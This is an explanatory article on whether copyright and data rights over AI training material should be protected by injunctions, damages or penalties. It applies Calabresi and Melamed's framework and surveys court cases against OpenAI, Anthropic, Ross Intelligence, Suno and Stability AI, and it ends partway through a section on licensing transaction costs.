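# Should rights over AI training data be protected by injunctions or by damages?

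## What is the difference between protecting a right by injunction, by damages and by penalty?

AI developers train their models on very large collections of text, images, sound and code, much of which other people own or appear in. Copyright gives the owner of a work (the rightsholder) exclusive control over copying it, and data protection law gives the person a record is about (the data subject) some control over what others do with it. A developer that trains on such material without asking may therefore break the law, and a court that finds it did so has to choose what to order, which lawyers call the remedy.

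An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something, with sanctions for disobedience. Damages are a payment for the harm done. A penalty is a payment meant to punish or deter, regardless of the harm. A developer that faces an injunction has to get the owner's agreement before it trains, while one that faces only damages can train first and pay later. The remedy therefore affects how much owners earn and, in some cases, whether a model exists. Lawyers and economists developed much of the theory by studying disputes over pollution and land.

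### What a newspaper can ask for

The New York Times sued OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and its investor Microsoft in December 2023. According to the newspaper's *Third Amended Complaint* (2026), the two companies copied millions of its articles, some from its own websites and some from datasets others had assembled, to train OpenAI's GPT models. The Times owns more than 10 million registered works and earns millions of dollars a year from licences for commercial use. It says it spent months trying to agree a price with the two companies before it sued. PC Gamer reported the complaint's claim that a dataset OpenAI treated as high quality when it trained GPT-3, an early model, drew on nearly 210,000 Times web addresses, or 1.23% of its sources.

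Publishers cannot easily find out whether a model was trained on their articles. The New York Times (2026), reporting on its own case, said that in July 2026 several newspapers accused OpenAI of misleading the court for two years about whether it could search its training data for their articles. The newspapers asked the judge for monetary penalties.

The Times is seeking most of the remedies available under American copyright law: compensatory damages, statutory damages (a sum per work, within a range set by Congress), restitution and disgorgement of the defendants' gains, a permanent injunction, and the destruction of every GPT or other language model and training set that contains its works. According to Local News Matters, the destruction order would force OpenAI to delete trained models such as GPT-4 and the data it would need to rebuild them. At the start of November 2026 the judge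 had still not ruled on whether the copying was lawful, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. By then the news publishers in the case were suing over 10.8 million works.

If the Times won only money, OpenAI would pay and keep its models. If the Times won the injunction, OpenAI would have to stop using the articles or negotiate with the Times, which could refuse.

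### Who holds the right, and what protects it

The standard way to describe the difference comes from *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972), by the American legal scholars Calabresi and Melamed. They pointed out that a state makes two decisions whenever people's interests clash. It first decides who should prevail, for instance whether one neighbour may make noise or the other may have quiet. They called the winning position an entitlement. The state then decides how to protect the entitlement and whether its holder may sell it.

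Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement must buy it from the holder at a price the holder accepts. The state decides who owns the entitlement and leaves its value to the parties. Courts usually enforce this rule by injunction, which stops the taker and so leaves the owner free to name a price. Under a liability rule, others may take or destroy the entitlement if they pay a value set by the state, even if the owner would have wanted more. Damages work this way, and so does a statutory licence, where legislators let everyone use a class of works for a set payment. An inalienability rule forbids the sale even when both buyer and seller are willing.

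A property rule can protect things that nobody would call property, such as a person's body or private life, and a liability rule often protects ordinary land. Calabresi and Melamed stressed that one thing can fall under all of these rules in different situations. A property rule protects a man's house when a neighbour wants to buy it, and a liability rule protects it when the government takes it for a road. If he is drunk when he signs the sale, an inalienability rule applies, and the law treats the house as something he could not sell. Different rules could apply to training data too. A newspaper might be able to refuse a rival that wants to reprint its archive but have only a right to payment from a developer that wants to train on it. A ban on selling children's medical records for training, even with the parents' consent, would be an inalienability rule.

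Calabresi and Melamed's main reason for choosing a liability rule, even though it overrides the owner's own price, was that bargaining sometimes costs too much, especially with many owners. Whether this is true of AI training is an empirical question.

Earlier writing on pollution offered three options: the neighbour can stop the factory, the factory can pollute but must pay damages, or the factory can pollute freely unless the neighbour pays it to stop. Calabresi and Melamed added a fourth, under which the neighbour can stop the factory but must compensate it. Their example was a factory that burns cheap coal, employs poor workers and dirties the air of a rich part of town. Under an injunction or damages, the workers might lose their jobs. If the homeowners could force the factory to burn better coal but had to cover the cost, the air would improve and the workers would keep their wages.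 Courts rarely impose this rule, mostly because a judge would struggle to divide the bill among thousands of homeowners, but Calabresi and Melamed thought that legislatures often reach the same result by other means.

For training data, the fourth rule would let a publisher force a developer to remove the publisher's archive from a model if the publisher paid for the retraining. This seems an odd remedy for copying, and the Times seems unlikely to propose it. It is more appealing when the developer built the model in good faith and the publisher objected years later. Calabresi and Melamed made a similar point about a factory that was burning cheap coal before anyone built expensive houses nearby.

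### One archive under each rule

Suppose a developer would gain 100 from training on a newspaper's archive, and the newspaper would lose 60 because some of its paying readers would use the model instead. Training would then produce a net gain of 40.

If the newspaper can get an injunction, the developer needs a licence. The newspaper will accept no less than 60 and the developer will pay no more than 100, so they settle on a price in between, which depends on how well each bargains. If the newspaper can get only damages, and the court measures its loss correctly, the developer trains, pays 60 and keeps 40, and the newspaper ends up where it started. The training happens either way, but the newspaper gets a share of the 40 only with the injunction.

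Courts do not always measure the loss correctly. Calabresi and Melamed imagined a landowner who says his plot is worth $12,000 to him when his neighbours have sold identical plots for $10,000. He may be bluffing or he may love the place, and an official who sets the price cannot tell which. Suppose the court puts the newspaper's loss at 40 when it is really 60. The developer still trains and now keeps 60, while the newspaper is 20 worse off than if nobody had used its archive. The total gain is still 40, because the mistake only moved money from the newspaper to the developer.

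If the developer's gain falls to 50 while the newspaper's loss stays at 60, training destroys 10 in value. Under an injunction, no price would be acceptable to both, so the developer does not train. Accurate damages of 60 have the same effect, since the developer would pay 60 to gain 50. But if damages are set at 40, the developer trains and keeps 10 after paying, while the newspaper is left 20 worse off. The court has no way of noticing the net loss of 10, because the developer has paid all it owed.

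| Rule | Developer would gain 100 | Developer would gain 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Injunction, with a licence at 80 if they agree | Trains. Developer +20, owner +20 | No licence and no training. Both 0 |
| Accurate damages of 60 | Trains. Developer +40, owner 0 | No training. Both 0 |
| Damages wrongly at 40 | Trains. Developer +60, owner −20 | Trains. Developer +10, owner −20 |
| Free use | Trains. Developer +100, owner −60 | Trains, if the owner does not buy it off. Developer +50, owner −60 |
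| Owner may stop the training by paying the developer's lost gain | Owner lets it go ahead. Developer +100, owner −60 | Owner pays 50 and there is no training. Developer +50, owner −50 |

The bottom row is Calabresi and Melamed's fourth rule. If the court's figures are right, it leads to the same decisions about training as accurate damages do, but the payment goes in the opposite direction. They concluded that a state that has to use a liability rule can still give the entitlement to whichever side it thinks fairer.

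The parties can sometimes correct a court's mistake themselves. With damages at 40 and a gain of 50, the developer would net only 10 and the newspaper would lose 20, so the newspaper could offer the developer 15 to leave the archive alone. That might work once, but the next developer could make the same threat.

Injunctions work badly when deals are expensive to make. In the example with a gain of 100, if finding the owner, agreeing terms and checking compliance would together cost more than 40, no one signs a licence, and a use that would have left everyone better off does not happen. Damages, on the other hand, work badly when courts misjudge the price, and much of the disagreement over training data is about which of these problems is bigger.

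### Payment for the loss, for the gain, and as punishment

Courts can calculate a payment in several ways. Compensation is based on the owner's loss and aims to put the owner back where it was. Disgorgement of profits is based on the wrongdoer's gain and aims to make the wrong unprofitable. (Restitution, which the Times also requests, is an older and wider term for handing back what one gained at another's expense.) Stahl and Tashman, in *Plaintiff's Actual Damages and Defendant's Profits*, quote a description of compensation and disgorgement as "two sides of the damages coin". A penalty is based on neither the loss nor the gain, but on what legislators or judges think will punish the act or discourage the next one.

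In the first version of the archive example, compensation is 60, disgorgement is 100, and a penalty could be 150. A developer that expects to hand over its whole gain has no reason to take the archive and would do better to buy a licence at 80. Disgorgement, unlike compensation, therefore gives developers a reason to ask first, much as an injunction does, so long as the court can work out the gain and the owner finds out about the copying.

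Calabresi and Melamed explained why a penalty might go beyond both measures. One reason the law charges a thief more than the value of what he stole is that many thieves escape. But even if the police caught every thief, they argued, charging only the official price would let anyone take other people's property for a fee. The law therefore adds what they called an "undefinable kicker" to protect the rule that people must ask first. They contrasted the thief with the careless driver, who cannot bargain beforehand because he does not know whom he will hit. In this respect, a developer that scrapes a known newspaper's website looks more like the thief, while one that collects billions of pages by unknown authors looks rather more like the driver.

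American copyright law mixes all of these. Under the U.S. Code's *Remedies for infringement*, an owner can recover its actual damages plus any of the infringer's profits that come from the infringement and are not already counted in the damages. If the newspaper's 60 in lost sales were part of the developer's 100 in profit, the award would be 60 in damages and 40 in profits, not 160. To establish the profits, the owner needs to prove only the infringer's gross revenue. The infringer then has to show which costs to deduct and how much of the profit came from other sources. For a model trained on thousands of sources, working out how much profit came from the others could take up most of the trial.

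An owner can instead choose statutory damages, which require no proof of loss and range from $750 to $30,000 for each work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. These sums are partly compensation for losses that are hard to prove and partly a penalty. According to the legislative notes in CustomsMobile's *Historical and Revision Notes*, a realistic minimum preserves the provision's "intended deterrent effect". Because damages are set per work, the total grows very large for an archive. At $750 each, 10.8 million works would come to $8.1 billion if a court counted every one separately.

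Destruction is a separate remedy from both injunctions and payment. Copyright law first used it for objects such as unlawful books and printing plates, and judges have some discretion over it. The legislative notes in the U.S. Code (2001) explain that a court could instead order the infringing articles sold, delivered to the copyright owner, or dealt with in some other way that avoids "needless waste". The AI version is a model deletion order, which compels a developer to destroy a model built on unlawfully used data. American regulators call their version algorithmic disgorgement, because the developer gives up its gain in the form of the model rather than money. But the developer loses far more than that gain, because a model contains what training drew from every source. An order in favour of one owner therefore also destroys what came from licensed material, public-domain material and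 everyone else's work.

### Where the copies are

The effect of an injunction depends on how developers make a model. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) describes the process. A neural network is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. Software feeds the network examples, measures how far its output is from the right one, and changes the weights slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions the network produces useful output, and the finished set of weights is the model.

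Copying happens at several points along the way, and a court could act at any of them.

- **Collection.** Developers download works, move them between storage systems, convert them to other formats and filter them into subsets, and each step makes copies. An injunction could bar a developer from collecting an owner's works.
- **The stored dataset.** Major developers often keep their datasets for later projects, according to press reports that the Copyright Office cites. A court could order the deletion of the owner's files, which costs little and leaves existing models as they are.
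- **Training.** The developer copies the dataset to fast storage and loads it in batches, some of which may last only moments. An order here could forbid future training runs on the material.
- **The weights.** Models sometimes memorise training material, meaning that they retain it closely enough to reproduce it, and experts dispute how much. A court could order the developer to delete the model, to retrain it without the material, or to attempt machine unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had not been in its training.
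- **Outputs.** A model may produce text or images close to the originals. An order could require filters that block them, and the developer would keep whatever else it gained from the training.

The Copyright Office thinks that a model's weights contain a copy of a work only where they have retained substantial protected expression from it. It reasons that if a model can reproduce a work that the user did not supply, the work must be in the model in some form. Where the weights do contain a copy, others who copy them may infringe too, even if they had no part in the training. This matters for models that anyone can download. In 2025 people downloaded one version of Meta's Llama 3 more than six million times in a month, and a court order against Meta would not remove any of those copies.

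Many chatbots also fetch web pages when a user asks a question and feed them to the model. This process, called retrieval, makes copies too, even of articles never used in training. If a publisher won an injunction against training alone, chatbots could still summarise its articles in their answers.

### Whether training needs permission at all

All of this assumes that the owner has a right to protect. In the United States that depends mainly on fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the user copied and the effect on the work's market. According to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026), American courts had not settled how fair use applies to AI training by 5 November 2026. In late September, however, a federal appeals court upheld a ruling that Ross Intelligence, which trained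 a legal research service on material from Thomson Reuters' Westlaw, had infringed copyright (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides With Thomson Reuters In Battle Over AI Training*, 2026). OpenAI has published excerpts from 20 court filings that support fair use, one of them from the US government.

The answer may also differ between stages. In a 2025 case against Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, the judge considered training on books separately from the company's storage of pirated copies in a central library, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026). In the New York Times case, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, has taken the position that the training is probably fair use but that fetching and reproducing web pages probably is not, according to Rijo.

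In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, a finding of fair use gives the entitlement to the developer, so there is nothing to remedy. Whether training needs permission is therefore a separate question from what the remedy should be when a developer trains without it, though people on both sides often argue as if they were the same. Some developers and investors say that training must be fair use because nobody could obtain licences for so many works. That is a good argument against an injunction, but it has little force against a rule under which the developer trains and pays, since the developer would not have to find every owner in advance. Many artists and publishers argue that training must require consent because it takes away their income. Lost income is a reason to pay them, but giving them a veto needs further argument.

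Whether AI training infringes copyright can be considered separately from which remedy should apply. The International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE) told the Copyright Office that training may well fall outside fair use under current doctrine. It also worried that item-by-item licensing could cost so much that it would block useful systems, and it pointed to compulsory (or statutory) licences, which lawmakers had used for similar problems before. Some objections do apply to both questions. The venture capital firm a16z told the Copyright Office that the cost of copyright liability would kill or badly hamper AI development. Protecting the right by damages instead of injunctions would not answer that objection, because developers would still have to pay.

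The question here is what remedy a court or regulator should order if a developer needed permission to train on data and trained without it.

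## What have courts ordered so far when training was said to infringe copyright?

By December 2026, three American lawsuits over AI training had gone far enough to show how judges there approach remedies, and none had produced an order to stop training. In Germany, a Munich court granted injunctions in both cases that the country's music licensing society brought against AI companies. Neither ruling was final when lawyers reported on them in August 2026. The difference between the countries comes partly from their laws on injunctions and partly from what the claimants asked for.

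### The American test for an injunction

Under American copyright law, a court "may" grant an injunction on terms it considers reasonable. For decades, many judges banned the infringing use almost automatically once the owner had proved its case. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a patent case.

MercExchange owned a patent on a way of running an online marketplace. It tried to sell eBay a licence, the talks failed, and a jury later found that eBay had infringed. The trial judge refused to order eBay to stop, partly because MercExchange had been willing to sell licences and did not run a marketplace of its own. An appeals court reversed that decision, on the general rule that a patent owner gets an injunction except in rare circumstances. The Supreme Court rejected both approaches. It held that an owner who wants a permanent injunction must show four things:

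1. it has suffered an irreparable injury;
2. damages and similar remedies cannot adequately compensate for that injury;
3. the balance of hardships between the two sides favours an injunction;
4. an injunction would not harm the public interest.

Irreparable injury means harm that a later payment could not repair, such as a ruined reputation or permanently lost customers. In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, *eBay* lets a judge decide, after the infringement, whether a property rule or a liability rule protects the right.

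The Supreme Court would not treat a willingness to license as a bar to an injunction, which matters here because most of the companies suing AI developers sell licences. Its examples were university researchers and lone inventors, who may reasonably prefer licensing a patent to building a product and could still meet the test for an injunction. In a separate opinion, Justice Kennedy worried about owners who use the threat of an injunction mainly to raise the price of a licence.

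The Court did not confine its reasoning to patents. It noted that it had repeatedly refused to let an injunction follow automatically from copyright infringement. In *New York Times v. Tasini* (2001), freelance writers won a case against the newspaper for letting electronic databases reproduce their articles without permission. The Court said that an injunction need not follow, and that the two sides, or if necessary the courts and Congress, could work out a way to pay the writers. The Times is now the plaintiff in a similar dispute with OpenAI.

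Lower courts then applied *eBay* to copyright cases. In 2010 the federal appeals court that covers New York threw out a preliminary ban on an unauthorised sequel to *The Catcher in the Rye*. It agreed that J. D. Salinger would probably win, but the trial judge had presumed irreparable harm instead of requiring proof. The appeals court for California dropped the same presumption in 2011. In 2019 the Third Circuit, which covers Delaware, set aside an injunction against a book by a former bank chief executive because infringement alone did not justify the order.

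An owner can also ask for a preliminary injunction, which lasts until the trial. The test is similar, except that the owner must show it is likely to win and likely to suffer irreparable harm in the meantime. Copyright cases against AI companies take years, so much of an injunction's practical value depends on getting one early.

### Song lyrics and Anthropic

Universal Music, Concord and other music publishers sought an injunction over AI training in a suit they filed against Anthropic in October 2023. The eight publishers had exclusive rights to millions of compositions, according to Sookman (2025), in *AI copyright litigation recent legal developments*. Music Business Worldwide's *UMG's AI training injunction request shot down by judge in Anthropic lawsuit* reports that they accused Anthropic of training Claude on lyrics from at least 500 songs, by artists including Beyoncé and the Rolling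 Stones.

The publishers complained that Claude gave users song lyrics and that Anthropic copied lyrics to train it. TorrentFreak's *Anthropic Scores Preliminary Victory in AI-Copyright Clash Against Music Companies* reports that a joint stipulation settled the first complaint for the duration of the case, so the judge had to rule only on training. Anthropic agreed to keep its existing filters against reproducing lyrics and to apply them to new models, which was a small concession. The publishers' remaining request, a ban on using their lyrics in future training, went much further.

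Judge Eumi K. Lee refused on 25 March 2025 to grant music publishers an injunction to stop Anthropic from training on their songs. One of her reasons was the injunction's scope, which she called "elusive and poorly defined", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Beats Publishers' Injunction Bid in AI Music Suit* (2025). The publishers could not say how many songs it would cover, and she saw "no manageable process" for enforcing it. TechSpot reported that it might have covered hundreds of thousands of songs instead of the 500 in the complaint. Anthropic had argued that excluding an undefined amount of unknown material from its training data would be "virtually impossible", according to Silicon Republic's *Anthropic wins against music publishers with rejected injunction* (2025).

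This objection seems right up to a point. A company that breaches an injunction is in contempt of court, so it needs to know what the order forbids. Lyrics also appear across the web, on fan pages and in forum posts, and a developer cannot remove them without a list of the songs and a way to find every copy. But the problem is mostly in the drafting, and publishers could have fixed much of it by asking again with a fixed list of titles and the text of each song.

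Her other reason, that the publishers had not shown irreparable harm, would be harder to overcome. Anthropic (2024) had argued in its written opposition that training caused no such harm, and that the publishers were unlikely to win because training was a transformative fair use. The publishers replied that unlicensed training was damaging the market for licensing lyrics to AI companies. Judge Lee answered that nobody yet knew whether the law gave them such a market, because no court had settled whether training needed a licence. She would not grant extraordinary relief based on a right they had not established.

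Even if the publishers win on fair use, lost licence fees are a weak basis for an injunction, because evidence that AI companies will pay for lyrics also helps show that damages would compensate the publishers. An owner has a better argument for an injunction if it refuses to license at all, or if it fears that a model will permanently drive away its readers.

After the ruling, the publishers said they would "vigorously" pursue money damages, Music Business Worldwide reported. A day later the judge dismissed their claims that Anthropic was liable for infringement by Claude's users and had removed copyright information from the lyrics, but she let them try again, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Nixes Most of Music Publishers' AI Copyright Suit* (2025). In October 2025 she allowed the rewritten claims to go ahead. In January 2026 the publishers sued again, accusing Anthropic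 of pirating more than 20,000 songs and putting the possible damages above $3 billion. The dispute began partly as an attempt to stop training, but it is now mostly about how much Anthropic should pay.

### A finding of infringement with nothing left to stop

Thomson Reuters has done better than the publishers on whether training infringes. Its opponent, Ross Intelligence, built a search engine that answered legal questions in plain language with passages from about ten million public-domain court opinions. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* that Ross trained the software on about 25,000 memos from a contractor, each with a question and four to six passages that the contractor's staff had graded from "great" to irrelevant. To save effort, the writers based thousands of the questions on headnotes, the short summaries of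 legal points that Thomson Reuters' editors add to opinions on Westlaw.

An expert for Ross accepted that the questions closely resembled 2,830 of the headnotes. The trial judge reviewed these himself and found that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying of 2,243. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit upheld his ruling that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's use was not fair. The appeal judges gave a lot of weight to competition, as Ross advertised against Westlaw, charged similar prices and won over some law firms. Ross's software was not generative and never showed its users a headnote, so the infringement lay entirely in the training.

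The Third Circuit did not order a remedy, because the appeal concerned only originality and fair use. The case now goes back to the trial court. Before any remedy is set, that court must deal with the issues the partial judgment did not cover, including a claim that Ross interfered with Thomson Reuters' contracts.

A remedy against Ross may achieve little because the company closed in early 2021, blaming the lawsuit for its failure to raise more money. Thomson Reuters could ask for a permanent injunction, but it would have to meet the *eBay* test, and a search engine that has been offline for more than five years seems unlikely to cause continuing harm. An injunction might still be useful if someone wanted to buy and revive the software. Damages are available in principle, but Thomson Reuters can collect only from Ross's remaining assets and any insurance.

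The lawsuit shut Ross down more than four years before a judge found that it had infringed. An injunction could hardly have done more, and it would have required proof first. Unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, a small developer cannot afford to defend itself, so it may face something close to a veto whatever remedy the law provides.

### The Anthropic books settlement

The largest payment so far came from a case in which the judge thought the training was lawful. Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic on behalf of writers whose books it had copied. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books from online collections. It had also bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them.

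In June 2025 Judge William Alsup treated these acts separately. He held that training Claude on books was highly transformative and fair use, and that scanning books Anthropic had bought was also fair use. But he refused to excuse the pirated copies, which Anthropic had kept in a permanent central library whether or not it used them for training. He said that buying a copy of a book later would not remove Anthropic's liability for pirating it, though it might affect the size of statutory damages.

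The authors therefore could not get an injunction against training unless they won an appeal, but they had a strong claim for damages. Judge Alsup allowed the case to proceed as a class action, so a jury could have awarded statutory damages for each of several hundred thousand books. The parties announced a settlement in September 2025, and the court gave it final approval on 20 July 2026.

Anthropic agreed to pay at least $1.5 billion for 482,460 books, or about $3,100 a book before lawyers' fees. The number of books is far smaller than seven million because many files were duplicates and because the class covered only books with a timely copyright registration and a standard book number. Anthropic also agreed to destroy the pirated files, but it did not have to destroy or retrain any model. In return, the authors gave up claims over past conduct only. They can still sue over Claude's outputs,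 and Anthropic did not get a licence for future training.

Authors received substantial payments and the models stayed in use, so supporters of damages might cite this settlement as a case in which payment worked. But the money was for piracy, and a developer that bought and scanned every book would have owed nothing under Judge Alsup's ruling. Both parties also settled because they feared a trial, so the settlement is better evidence of what a threat of statutory damages is worth than of what a court would order.

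### Nine songs in Munich

GEMA, which licenses music for German composers, lyricists and publishers, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. The Regional Court of Munich I (LG München I) ruled on 11 November 2025. The full judgment is *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025).

GEMA's lawyers had switched off ChatGPT's web search and asked it simple questions, such as what the words of a named song were or how its chorus went. It reproduced most of the lyrics of five songs. For the other four, it got a verse or a chorus right and made up the rest. Nobody disputed that the lyrics had been in the training data, and the court concluded that the models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, had memorised them. It found that copyright protected even short passages, including a 25-word chorus, and that the invented lines around them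 did not help OpenAI's defence.

The court made several orders:

- OpenAI must stop reproducing the nine lyrics in its models and in ChatGPT's answers. Each breach can bring a fine of up to €250,000, or detention for up to six months.
- It must tell GEMA how far it used the lyrics and what revenue it earned from doing so.
- It must pay damages, which the court will be able to calculate once GEMA has that information.
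- Once the judgment is final, GEMA may publish the order in a national newspaper at OpenAI's expense.

The court rejected one of GEMA's claims, that crediting garbled lyrics to their real authors violated the authors' personality rights.

OpenAI opposed the injunction. It argued that an order of such uncertain reach might force it to withdraw ChatGPT from Germany, which would be out of all proportion to nine songs, and that GEMA exists to sell licences and so had no real interest in stopping anyone from using the songs. If the court banned the copying, OpenAI wanted at least six months to comply because of the development work required.

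The court refused the extra time. GEMA's lawyers had sent OpenAI a warning letter on 6 November 2024, a year before the judgment, and OpenAI said that training a new model took six months, so the court reasoned that it could have trained one already. This is rather severe, because the court accepted that no higher court had settled how far copyright or its exceptions reached in such cases, and it was in effect expecting OpenAI to retrain its main product because a claimant had written to it.

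On proportionality, the court noted that German patent law now allows a judge to refuse an injunction that would cause exceptional hardship. It left open whether anything similar applies in copyright, because OpenAI had not shown such hardship. The court reasoned that some hardship is a normal result of an injunction. It added that users' interest in the service could count only indirectly, that they could turn to other providers, and that OpenAI could avoid the ban by taking a licence.

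OpenAI then asked to pay compensation instead of stopping. Section 100 of the German Copyright Act allows this if an injunction would cause the infringer disproportionate harm and the infringer acted neither deliberately nor carelessly. The court held that OpenAI had been at least careless. A 2021 study had shown that GPT-2, one of its earlier models, had memorised training data, and one of the researchers worked at OpenAI, so the company knew from then on that its models might contain copies. It also could not rely on the law being unsettled, because it had not shown that it took legal advice or that it had no reason to expect a ruling against it.

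If other courts follow this reasoning, section 100 will help developers of large language models little, because all of them now know that models memorise training data.

The judgment is not final. The case was still before the Munich appeals court in August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026). GEMA can enforce the injunction in the meantime if it deposits security of €200,000 for the part on models and €200,000 for the part on outputs. OpenAI wanted the security to reflect its lost profits over about 18 months, but the court said OpenAI had not substantiated the figure.

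### Is the model itself a copy?

The Munich injunction applies to OpenAI's finished models because the court, LG München I, found that they contained copies of the songs. That finding matters more in Europe than in the United States because European Union law lets developers copy works for computer analysis (text and data mining) unless the owner has reserved the right. The court accepted that this exception covers the copies a developer makes to assemble a training dataset, which GEMA had not sued over. But it held that the exception does not cover copies inside the model, because they do not help the analysis.

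OpenAI argued that a model contains no such copies because its parameters reflect patterns learned from the whole dataset, nobody can point to the part that represents a particular song, and the probability of a given sequence of words exists only after a user types a prompt. The court replied that a work is fixed in the model if it has passed into the parameters and people can perceive it with technical help, even if nobody can find its exact location. It found that people here needed only a chatbot, a screen and a simple question.

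The order therefore bars OpenAI from having these lyrics in its models without GEMA's consent, but the court did not prohibit it from assembling a dataset that includes them. A developer that could train a model on songs without the model memorising them might be able to comply. The court added that if developers cannot prevent memorisation, the exception does not cover training on protected works at all.

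An English court had reached what looks like the opposite conclusion a week earlier. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about training during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom, as Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd* explains. It also dropped its claim about outputs after Stability blocked the prompts in question. That left a claim about bringing the model into the country. British law forbids a business from importing or distributing an article that it has reason to believe is an "infringing copy". Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was one because making its weights in Britain would have infringed copyright, according to *Getty Images v Stability AI* (Adde, 2026).

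In Getty's case against Stability AI, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith held on 4 November 2025 that a model that does not store or reproduce any copyright works, and never has, is not an infringing copy, as Engadget's *UK High Court sides with Stability AI over Getty in copyright case* reported. Getty therefore had no basis in copyright for an injunction against the model.

The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. Getty did not claim that Stable Diffusion's weights stored its photographs, but argued that the model could be an infringing copy anyway. The Munich court based its ruling on its finding that GPT-4 and GPT-4o did contain the songs. An English judge who accepted similar evidence of memorisation might well call a model an infringing copy, and a German judge who saw no such evidence would have no copy in the model to ban. The US Copyright Office also takes the view that whether weights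 are copies depends on whether they have memorised the works.

The English ruling matters for remedies, though, because it lets a company train abroad, where copyright owners may have no claim, and then sell the model in Britain without their permission as long as the model stores none of their work. The judge gave Getty leave to appeal on this point, calling it a question on which "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ" (UK High Court, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*). The appeal was still pending in May 2026. Getty won a finding of trade mark infringement, but the judge refused its request for a penal notice, a formal warning that disobeying a court order can lead to punishment, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*.

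### A German ban on training in America

GEMA's second case tested whether a developer could escape German courts by training elsewhere. Suno, an American company, sells a service that generates songs on request. The judgment of 31 July 2026 (LG München I, 2026) concerns six pieces of music, including "Daddy Cool", "Forever Young" and the chorus of "Mambo No. 5". Suno had trained its models in the United States on millions of complete recordings. It had taken the disputed works from YouTube with software that bypassed the site's download protection.

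GEMA's staff and lawyers gave Suno's service the original lyrics, the title and a musical style, and it produced songs that GEMA considered confusingly similar to the originals. Suno objected that GEMA had engineered the results. For one song, GEMA had entered the same prompt 176 times and chosen the output that showed the infringement most clearly. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* (2026) explains that the court rejected the objection because the prompts left the melody open and the model supplied it. Suno's objection still has some merit, because very few models will pass if a developer has to answer for the worst of 176 attempts.

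The court also ruled on the American training. It relied on a German statute that lets collecting societies, but not publishers or record labels, sue in one place over related infringements abroad. It then applied American law and concluded that Suno's copying was not fair use. Bristows says the court distinguished the ruling for Anthropic on books, and a similar one for Meta, because the authors in those cases had not shown outputs close to their works or harm to their market. Suno's outputs were close to the original works, and the court thought they could replace the originals.

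This injunction goes further than the one against OpenAI. Suno must not copy the six works in the United States to train a model that generates music. It also must not store them in a model in Germany, offer a model trained on them there, or produce adaptations like those GEMA put in evidence. Each breach again carries a fine of up to €250,000, and Suno owes damages that the court has yet to calculate. The training ban may be difficult to enforce, since Suno trains only in America and GEMA would probably need an American court's help. The ban on offering the model in Germany is a more practical threat. When Bristows wrote, Suno could still appeal.

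### How readily judges grant injunctions

Under German law, a copyright owner who proves infringement gets an injunction if there is a risk of repetition, and courts presume that risk from the infringement itself. A defendant can usually remove the presumption only by signing an unconditional promise to stop, with a penalty for breaking it, and OpenAI had not signed one. The owner does not have to show that money would be inadequate. An American judge, by contrast, has to weigh the harm to both sides and to the public before granting an injunction.

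German and American courts differ most clearly in how they treat licences. The Munich court said that OpenAI could avoid the injunction by buying a licence, and treated this as a reason to grant it. In America, the possibility of a licence tends to help the developer, because an owner who would have accepted a fee has trouble showing that money cannot compensate it. American courts would also have given more weight to OpenAI's argument that its service benefits education and research, because the public interest is one of the four factors they consider before granting an injunction.

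Still, the cases so far may make American courts look more reluctant to grant injunctions than they are. Judge Lee refused a preliminary order before any court had decided whether Anthropic's training was unlawful, while the Munich judges ruled after full hearings and had found infringement. GEMA attached the words of nine songs to its claim, but the American publishers could not say which songs their ban would cover. That was one of Judge Lee's two reasons for refusing. The other was that she saw no irreparable harm, so she might have refused a ban on 500 named songs too.

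Owners sometimes lose in German courts too. In *Kneschke v LAION*, a photographer's case about a dataset of images for training AI, a Hamburg court held in 2024 that making the dataset could fall within the exceptions for text and data mining. A higher court upheld the ruling in December 2025, according to Bristows. An owner who proves infringement in Germany can easily get an injunction, but under these exceptions much of the copying behind a model may not be infringement.

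No judge in the three American cases has yet had to decide whether to ban a working AI product after a final finding that its training was unlawful. Anthropic won on the training claim and settled the claim over pirated books, and Ross had shut down. The New York Times has asked for such a ban against OpenAI, whose models are still on sale.

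## Could AI developers get permission from everyone whose work they use?

An injunction makes developers get permission before they train, and the most common objection is that they cannot ask everyone. President Trump said in mid-2025 that paying for everything an AI system reads was "not doable" (quoted in Jurcys and Fenwick, *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, 2026). Publishers reply that developers would need only a manageable number of licences and can afford them. The two sides disagree about transaction costs, the costs of finding owners, agreeing terms and enforcing them.

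### A million works at ten dollars each

Later writers turned Calabresi and Melamed's reasoning into a rule of thumb that property rules are better when bargaining is easy, because the parties know their own interests better than a judge does, and liability rules are better when bargaining is difficult.

Suppose each of a million works would add $10 of value to a model, and each owner would lose $2 from the training and accept any payment above that. Finding an owner, checking that she owns the work and signing a contract costs $50. A licence then costs at least $52 for something worth $10, so the developer signs none. Without the $50 cost, the developer and the owners would have agreed to licences and shared $8 million in gains.

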